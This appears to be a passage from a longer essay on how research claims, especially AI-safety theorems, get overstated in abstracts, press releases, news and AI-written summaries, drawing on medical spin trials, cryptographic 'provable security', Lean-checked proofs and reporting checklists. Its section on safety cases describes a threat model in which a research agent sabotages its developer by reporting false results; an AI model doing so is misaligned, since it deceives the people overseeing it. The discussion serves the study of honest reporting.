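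Three hundred clinicians with experience of running, publishing or reviewing research each read one abstract and rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the average rating was 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the measured one. Clinicians who read the spun version also thought the trial was less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem without fully correcting for it. Even so, they were more interested in reading the full article.

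Spin had a larger effect on people without research training. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) tested news stories on 900 members of an online health community, nearly all of them patients. Spin raised the benefit that readers expected by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early human trials and 2.3 for later randomised trials. The researchers suggest that the effect was larger than in clinicians because clinicians are better at interpreting research and because abstracts contain figures that news stories leave out. To produce the versions without spin, the researchers changed every headline, cut some interviews and added warnings, for example that fewer than 1 per cent of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval. The trials can't show which of these changes mattered most.

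A title that states a finding, such as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, may do less harm than many editors fear. In *Do declarative titles affect readers’ perceptions of research findings?* (2016), Wager, Altman and colleagues gave 144 doctors and students an abstract about an invented drug. Half saw a title saying that the drug reduces pain, and half saw a neutral one. After adjustment for readers' initial scepticism, belief in the drug was 2.4 points out of 100 lower with the assertive title, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the readers were attending lectures on how to evaluate evidence, and the assertive title matched the abstract, so the trial doesn't show that a title is harmless when it leaves out a condition.

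### From the abstract to the headline

Most people never see the abstract, so it also matters how far an exaggeration spreads. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

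| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims of cause from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger claims about humans from animal and other non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggeration in press releases and news can start in the paper's abstract. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* compares the abstracts, press releases and news coverage of 41 medical trials. Seventeen abstracts contained spin, and for 16 of them the press release and the news repeated it. Only three of the other 24 trials had a press release with spin.

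Both studies are observational, so they don't prove that exaggeration in the earlier text caused exaggeration in the later one. Some findings may be easy for anyone to exaggerate. But journalists rely on press releases, and scientists usually approve those releases, so Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists. The "uncontrollable superintelligence" headlines fit this pattern because they repeated a research institute's own release. The "kill switch" headlines were closer to the minority of cases in which journalists added most of the exaggeration.

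Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether more careful press releases would produce more careful news. They randomly assigned 312 releases from nine British press offices to four groups. One group received suggestions for matching the main claims to the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation. Another received a sentence explaining whether the study could establish a cause. The third received both, and the fourth received only a suggested synonym. The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

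In the 2,257 news items that followed, 56 per cent of headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had suggested better wording, and 52 per cent when they had not. Explanations of cause appeared in 15 per cent of stories with the suggestion and 10 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The effects were small partly because the press offices had already become more careful. Among releases about correlations, 82 per cent of main claims were suitably cautious without a suggestion and 91 per cent with one.

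The differences were much larger when Adams and colleagues grouped the press releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60 per cent of the time when the release's headline did, and 32 per cent when it did not. Even when a release contained an explanation of cause, only 20 per cent of news stories included one, compared with under 1 per cent when the release had none. Careful wording in headlines therefore carried over more often than explanations of cause. This grouping was not randomised, so other differences between the releases may explain part of these results.

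Caution did not seem to reduce coverage, though the evidence is weak. Journalists picked up 55 per cent of releases whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims, but those suggestions barely changed the releases, so they could hardly have changed the coverage. The rate was 66 per cent for releases that contained an explanation of cause and 52 per cent for the others, but press officers may have added explanations mainly to stories that were already likely to attract attention. Sumner and colleagues had found that exaggerated releases got into the news about 7 percentage points more often in all three categories. That gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and any gain in publicity from exaggeration seems small.

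### How far this applies to theorems

These trials show that the wording of a conclusion can change what expert readers believe. None of them tested the words "provably" or "guaranteed", or abstracts of theorem papers, but there is no obvious reason why mathematics would be an exception. The size of the effect may differ, because theorem abstracts usually mislead in different ways from the abstracts tested.

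Clinical abstracts with spin overstate an effect but often include the figures that contradict the claim. Theorem abstracts more often omit a condition, which leaves readers nothing to check the claim against. An expert could not tell from Nayebi's abstract that his many-round theorem needs a discount factor below 1/11.

*Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes a Japanese trial in which family doctors read abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion. The researchers added the main result wherever the original abstract had left it out. The doctors rated the treatment about equally beneficial whichever conclusion they read. So an overstatement may mislead readers most when the abstract lacks the information needed to correct it, as is usually the case when it omits an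 assumption.

Putting the missing assumption back into an abstract may not be enough to change how readers judge the result. The closest test of this is *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014), in which 300 clinicians read abstracts with or without a short statement of limitations, typically 27 words long. Their average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the statement and 4.6 without it, which was not a detectable difference.

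But these limitations were mostly ones that experienced readers already expect, such as small samples or unpublished negative results, and the researchers left the abstracts' conclusions unchanged. Few readers would guess that a theorem about off switches assumes a perfectly rational human, so a scope statement in a theorem abstract would give them more new information. Whether it would change their minds is untested. Judging by the medical evidence, authors would do better to put the condition in the main claim than to add it afterwards as a caveat.

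An experiment on theorem abstracts would be easy to run and easier to score than the medical ones. Researchers could give people one of the two abstracts about the storeroom robot and ask whether the theorem covers robots that learn by training. The correct answer is no, whereas nobody knows the correct rating for a cancer drug on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Summaries written by AI

Many people now read about research in summaries written by language models, and these summaries can omit conditions stated in the original paper. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It classed a conclusion as broad if the conclusion described a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. In one example,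 a trial found that a diabetes drug controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and the summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 abstracts had a broad conclusion, first after a simple request and then when the model was told not to introduce inaccuracies.

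| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries from three of these models less faithful. The Claude models were the most faithful, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. When several models summarised full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in summaries experts had written for doctors.

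All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so these rates should not be applied to current systems. The measure would also work badly for theorems. "Every optimal policy waits" is already in the present tense and covers a whole category, so Peters and Chin-Yee's method would not register a summary that dropped the word "optimal", even though this would change the meaning completely. A test for theorem summaries would have to check each assumption.

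Models can also pass on an exaggeration that is already in the abstract. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models the abstracts from Boutron's cancer trial. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than the 0.71 points it had added for clinicians. When asked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell spun abstracts from rewritten ones 97 per cent of the time, but spin still raised its ratings of the treatment. The models' plain-language summaries kept the spin. Three models that judged the summaries rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the source abstract had spin. No people took part in that test, so it doesn't show how much patients would have believed. Yun and colleagues also found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect.

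AI can spot spin on request, which makes it useful for checking papers before publication. *RIGOURATE* (2026) presents a method for scoring how well the rest of a machine-learning paper supports the claims in its abstract and introduction. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses an AI judge that labels a claim overstated if the results support only a weaker or narrower version. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers deliberately widened some of a paper's claims, such as by extending a result on one dataset to two. Their AI auditor caught every planted overclaim in three repetitions and raised only two false alarms.

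Planted errors are probably easier to catch than an author's own careful phrasing. Still, checking an abstract against the full text suits theorem papers, because a condition missing from the abstract is usually somewhere in the paper. In *The Off-Switch Game*, for example, a checker that compared the abstract with the conclusion could have pointed out the limitation that appears only in the latter.

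### The opposite error

Overstated summaries can also lead readers to underestimate AI systems. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses *underclaiming* for statements that make AI systems seem less capable than they are. Researchers often make such statements in reaction to hype. An exaggerated summary of an impossibility theorem has the same effect, because it makes AI seem more limited than the theorem proves.

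One of Bowman's examples concerns Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system trained only on text cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and something outside it. The argument doesn't predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions, because those tasks take place entirely in language, but later papers cited it as though it did. One used it to motivate a new way of training on text alone, which could not have helped if the argument was right.

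Other researchers cite old failures as if they were current. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that misleading sentences could fool programs that answer questions about a text. The best program they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of their test, and by 2019 a newer one scored 69. In 2020 papers were still citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick the model.

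Bowman argues that underclaiming damages researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust critics who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. He argues that underclaiming also leaves people unprepared for what later systems will do. He supports this with examples of careless citation rather than experiments on readers, so the harms are plausible but unmeasured.

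The Japanese trial provides some evidence that scepticism can go too far. Among doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 67 per cent of those who had led clinical research gave it a low score for validity, compared with 49 per cent of the others. But among doctors who read a sound conclusion, only half of the experienced researchers gave it a passing score, compared with about 60 per cent of the others. Tsujimoto and colleagues concluded that research experience may make doctors harsher about abstracts in general. People who have read several inflated theorem abstracts could likewise dismiss a result like Taylor's quantilizer bound, even though its main assumption is in the formula.

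## Rules that could keep readers calibrated

Readers who learn to distrust inflated abstracts may also start to distrust accurate ones, so a useful reporting rule has to require researchers to report both what a result establishes and what it doesn't. Cryptographers have argued about this longer than AI researchers have, because they were calling their systems "provably secure" by the 1990s.

### What "provable security" promised

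A security proof in cryptography is usually a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem mathematicians believe is hard. The guarantee depends on that belief being correct, and its strength depends on how much less efficient the solution is than the attack.

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway analysed a way of signing messages with RSA, a widely used encryption method. They proved that an attacker's chance of forging a signature is at most the chance of solving the underlying RSA problem in similar time, multiplied by roughly the number of *hashes* the attacker computes. A hash is a quick scrambling calculation that attackers can run on their own machines. Suppose an attacker computes 2⁶⁰ hashes and has a 2⁻⁶¹ chance of solving the RSA problem. The bound on forgery is then 1/2, too high to be reassuring. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron proved a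 better bound, which depends instead on the number of signatures the victim issues. If the victim issues 2³⁰ signatures in the same example, the bound is below one in 500 million.

The scheme was the same before and after Coron's paper, and "provably secure" accurately described it both times. A reader had to put numbers into the formula to see the difference between the two guarantees.

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made this one of their main complaints in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they first circulated in 2004 and followed with similar papers. They objected that cryptographers often recommended key sizes without allowing for the loss in the reduction, and that the word "proof" led users to expect certainty. They preferred the term "reductionist argument". They also pointed to RSA-OAEP, an encryption scheme that Bellare and Rogaway published with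 a proof in 1994. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish the level of security people had assumed, and other researchers had to repair it for RSA.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood the theory they attacked. Defenders of the theory could also point out that a theorist found the gap in the OAEP proof by checking a precise definition, and would have had nothing to check without one.

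Koblitz and Menezes were right to criticize the label "provable security", though the method their critics defended is sound. The better practice, now called *concrete security*, is to state the bound with all its factors and name the hard problem it relies on. Bellare and Rogaway were already doing this before the dispute began. Its main drawback is that it can embarrass researchers, because working out the numbers sometimes reveals that a theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sizes. Calculating Nayebi's many-round bound for ten rounds would have revealed this problem.

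### Thirty days of lattices in one page

Cryptographers recently tried a different remedy, in which outside experts publish their own account of a result on the day it appears. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on *lattice cryptography*, methods meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new quantum attack on the kind of problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel, saw the results in advance and published a short assessment the same day.

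According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of *c* log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component and *c* is a constant. That is far slower growth than anyone had expected, but the formula doesn't give the value of *c*. The standards use *n* = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8. If *c* were 1, the attack would take about 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which large conventional computers can manage. If *c* were 16, it would take about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps.

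CIRG therefore estimated how many quantum operations the attack would actually need. Even for the smallest versions of the standards, the estimate is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The new attack improves relative to earlier ones only as *n* grows. Doubling *n* to 512 would raise the exponent in the example from 64*c* to 81*c*, whereas the exponent of an ordinary exponential attack would double. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more components.

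CIRG also noted that Anthropic had found no better attack for conventional computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems with less structure. But CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and advised people to keep moving to the new standards at the highest security level they can support.

The headlines were less precise. ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) is an Associated Press story whose full headline adds "that protects the internet". CBS News' *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* (2026) and KQED's *Anthropic Has Found a Theoretical Way to Crack Advanced Encryption* (2026) use similar wording. All three suggest that there was no theoretical way to crack this encryption before, but there were already several faster ones.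 "Theoretical" is a real qualification, and KQED added below its headline that the attack may never be usable. The Associated Press reported in its second paragraph that nobody can use the findings for a practical attack, but it quoted the panel only on the need to work with AI companies.

Other journalists put the limit in the headline, including Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Page's (2026) headline, *No, Anthropic didn't break encryption. Here's why cryptographers are still worried*, is closest to the panel's view because it includes both the limit and the cryptographers' concern in eleven words.

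Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, went too far the other way, calling the announcement "a total nothing burger". Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare. People also expect it to keep secrets for decades, so a sudden weakening of the mathematics behind it matters even if nobody can exploit it.

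Five days after the papers came out, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found other weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. Anyone who had taken "nothing burger" as a general verdict on AI and encryption was badly misled. CIRG did not have to correct its statement, because it covered only the papers CIRG had read.

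It is impossible to tell how much the panel improved the coverage, since all these journalists could have read the same statement. The arrangement also allowed rumours to spread. Anthropic shared drafts on 16 November, and in the two weeks before publication people falsely claimed that RSA had fallen. Tangermann reports that the company's shares rose by more than 15 per cent on the day of the announcement. According to ABC News, the panel contributed to the rumours by putting up a web page for a "forthcoming statement".

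AI safety has no such panel, and its theorems rarely have to be assessed within hours. But a page by two or three outsiders, published with the paper, would have helped anyone writing about the "kill switch" in 2016. Ofer spent forty hours on the power-seeking theorems, which gives some idea of how long a careful page would take. A quicker version is the log that the computer scientist Richard DeMillo keeps on his blog. The entry on the lattice papers, Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), has three short items headed "claim", "catch" and "echo", and the last records how the press described the result.

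### Naming the statement that a machine checked

Anthropic's lattice proofs need a separate rule because they were published in Lean, a proof checker. Lean confirms that the proofs establish the formal statements, but Martin notes that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared those statements with the papers.

The theorem that Lean checks can differ widely from the one readers think it has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 gives a counterexample. Of 290 OpenAI results released in October with Lean code, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main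 theorem. In the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, the main theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side will naturally assume that they match.

One sentence naming the checked statement would prevent the mistake. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, carries a notice of this kind. The notice says that Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

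That checking takes the most work. Reading the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, means going through about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI managed to prove it. A slip in a theorem that intricate would probably have made it false. Safety theorems don't have this protection, because a careless definition of "safe" or "corrigible" usually makes a theorem easier to prove, as with the sorting program that always returns an empty list.

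### The assumptions behind seL4

Some engineers routinely publish their assumptions. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. It was one of the verified components on the helicopter that resisted expert hackers. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The project's website explains in plain language what the proof implies, such as the absence of certain common programming errors, and what it assumes.

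The developers assume, for example, that:

- the hardware works as documented, and nobody has tampered with it;
- the short sections written in assembly language are correct;
- the code that starts the kernel has set it up properly;
- devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, are absent or behave themselves.

A customer can act on a list like this. Someone who needs a network card knows to add hardware that restricts where the card can write. The developers have also used the list to decide what to prove next. It included the compiler until 2013, when researchers showed they could check the compiled program against the C code. The developers had warned that their confidentiality proof left out timing, so seL4's users had no reason to think it protected them when other researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre in 2018. These attacks extract secrets by measuring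 how long a processor takes.

These examples show that the list is useful to engineers, but nobody has measured whether it changes what a casual reader believes. The list also takes work to maintain, because the proofs cover only some processors and configurations. Most AI safety theorems would need a much shorter list. For example, Garber and colleagues stated the main assumptions of their off-switch model in four items.

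### A checklist with an "or" in it

In machine learning, conferences set the rules. Three years after Lipton and Steinhardt complained about "mathiness", NeurIPS began asking authors to complete a checklist. Among other things, authors must say whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's scope, and whether they have stated all the assumptions and given a complete proof for each theoretical result. In the current version, they must justify each answer, and the organisers reject papers submitted without the checklist.

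The checklist's questions are the right ones. Under its guidance, authors should state important assumptions alongside their claims, and may include ambitious goals as motivation if it is clear that the paper doesn't reach them. But they can do this in either the abstract or the introduction, so the checklist does little for readers who stop at the abstract, who are the most likely to be misled. Orseau and Armstrong would have passed, because they mention in the introduction that the reward function must be correct. Nayebi could truthfully have answered that his paper contains every assumption.

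Good figures on how many authors answer accurately are hard to find. The closest evidence is an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 by Alexander Goldberg and colleagues, in which authors volunteered 234 papers for a language model to compare with their checklist answers. Of those who answered a survey, more than 70 per cent found it useful and 70 per cent said they would revise something, though as volunteers they had a reason to care. Goldberg and colleagues also found that they could raise a paper's scores by inventing justifications, without improving the paper.

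This supports the worry that checklists become a formality, but evidence from medicine suggests that enforcement can help. Sally Hopewell and colleagues (2012) studied leading medical journals after the publication of a reporting checklist for abstracts of clinical trials. Abstracts improved at the journals whose editors enforced the checklist, and there was no similar improvement at the others. For theorem papers, a reviewer could identify the assumption whose failure would most weaken the result and check that the abstract states it. This would take a few minutes for someone who has already read the proof.

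### Arguments with the evidence attached

An abstract can state an assumption without giving any reason to believe it. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and oil industries avoid unsupported assumptions by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in which every claim is supported by further claims or by evidence.

Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outlined one for AI in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The system is an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Its developers train it through *debate*, in which one AI points out flaws in another's answers so that a human judge can assess work too difficult to check alone. The argument needs four claims to hold:

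- the agent has become good at debating;
- an agent that is good at debating is mostly honest;
- it does not become much less honest once in use;
- the company can tolerate some errors.

A theorem about debate could support the claim that good debaters are honest, but not the other three claims, which depend on tests, monitoring and how the company works. If each claim independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66 per cent. Readers can easily see this problem from the structure of a safety case, but not from an abstract that reports only the theorem. Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch and list the research problems to be solved before the argument becomes convincing.

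Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, are suspicious of this kind of borrowing. In a 2025 paper they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vague substitutes. Advanced AI has no settled threshold for acceptable risk. In older industries, the public and its regulators set that threshold, and engineers then had to show that a system stayed below it.

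The criticism is too harsh for the debate sketch, which is explicitly unfinished, but it does identify what is missing. "Can tolerate some errors" becomes a standard only when someone other than the company decides how many. Safety cases can also fail in industries that have used them for years. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been a box-ticking exercise by people who assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Somebody else has to check the evidence if the people who write a safety case already believe its conclusion.

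### A narrower abstract in fewer words

Researchers often say they have no room for assumptions in an abstract. Nayebi's corrigibility paper is a good test, because its theorems need so many. This version is shorter than his:

> An AI agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's approval. Its reward is a weighted sum of five terms, from heaviest to lightest: deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and task performance. In a single round, an agent that exactly maximises this sum always waits for approval, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and avoids measured impact. This holds however careless the person is, provided that some truthful message has no impact. Failures stay rare if the agent plans almost optimally and its learned reward is nearly right on every possible history, not just on average. Over many rounds, the guarantee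 covers only agents that almost ignore future rewards, and it weakens exponentially. How to train such an agent remains an open question. No program can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever violate these conditions.

The space came from cutting the claim to a complete solution, the comparison with other training methods, and the fast randomised test, whose proof doesn't work. The remaining result is still attractive. Its best feature is that the agent defers even to a careless overseer, which few readers of the original would have noticed.

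The rewrite also tries to meet the objection that nobody reads hedges by putting most of the conditions in the claims themselves. A reader can't read "always waits" without also reading "in a single round" and "exactly maximises". In the medical trials, a separate statement of limitations made no detectable difference to readers' confidence. Capitalising defined terms, as Turner proposed, would help a little more. A dated note like the one he added to his old forum post can warn later readers, but only those who go back to the original.

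The complaint that modest abstracts lose attention is harder to answer. The British trial with press releases found no sign that caution reduced coverage, but its evidence was weak, and it did not involve researchers competing for places at a conference. An author who writes "in a single round" may well lose readers to one who writes "the first complete formal solution". This is a good reason for conferences to require every theorem abstract to include the theorem's most fragile assumption, instead of leaving the choice to each author, so that nobody gains an advantage by omitting it.
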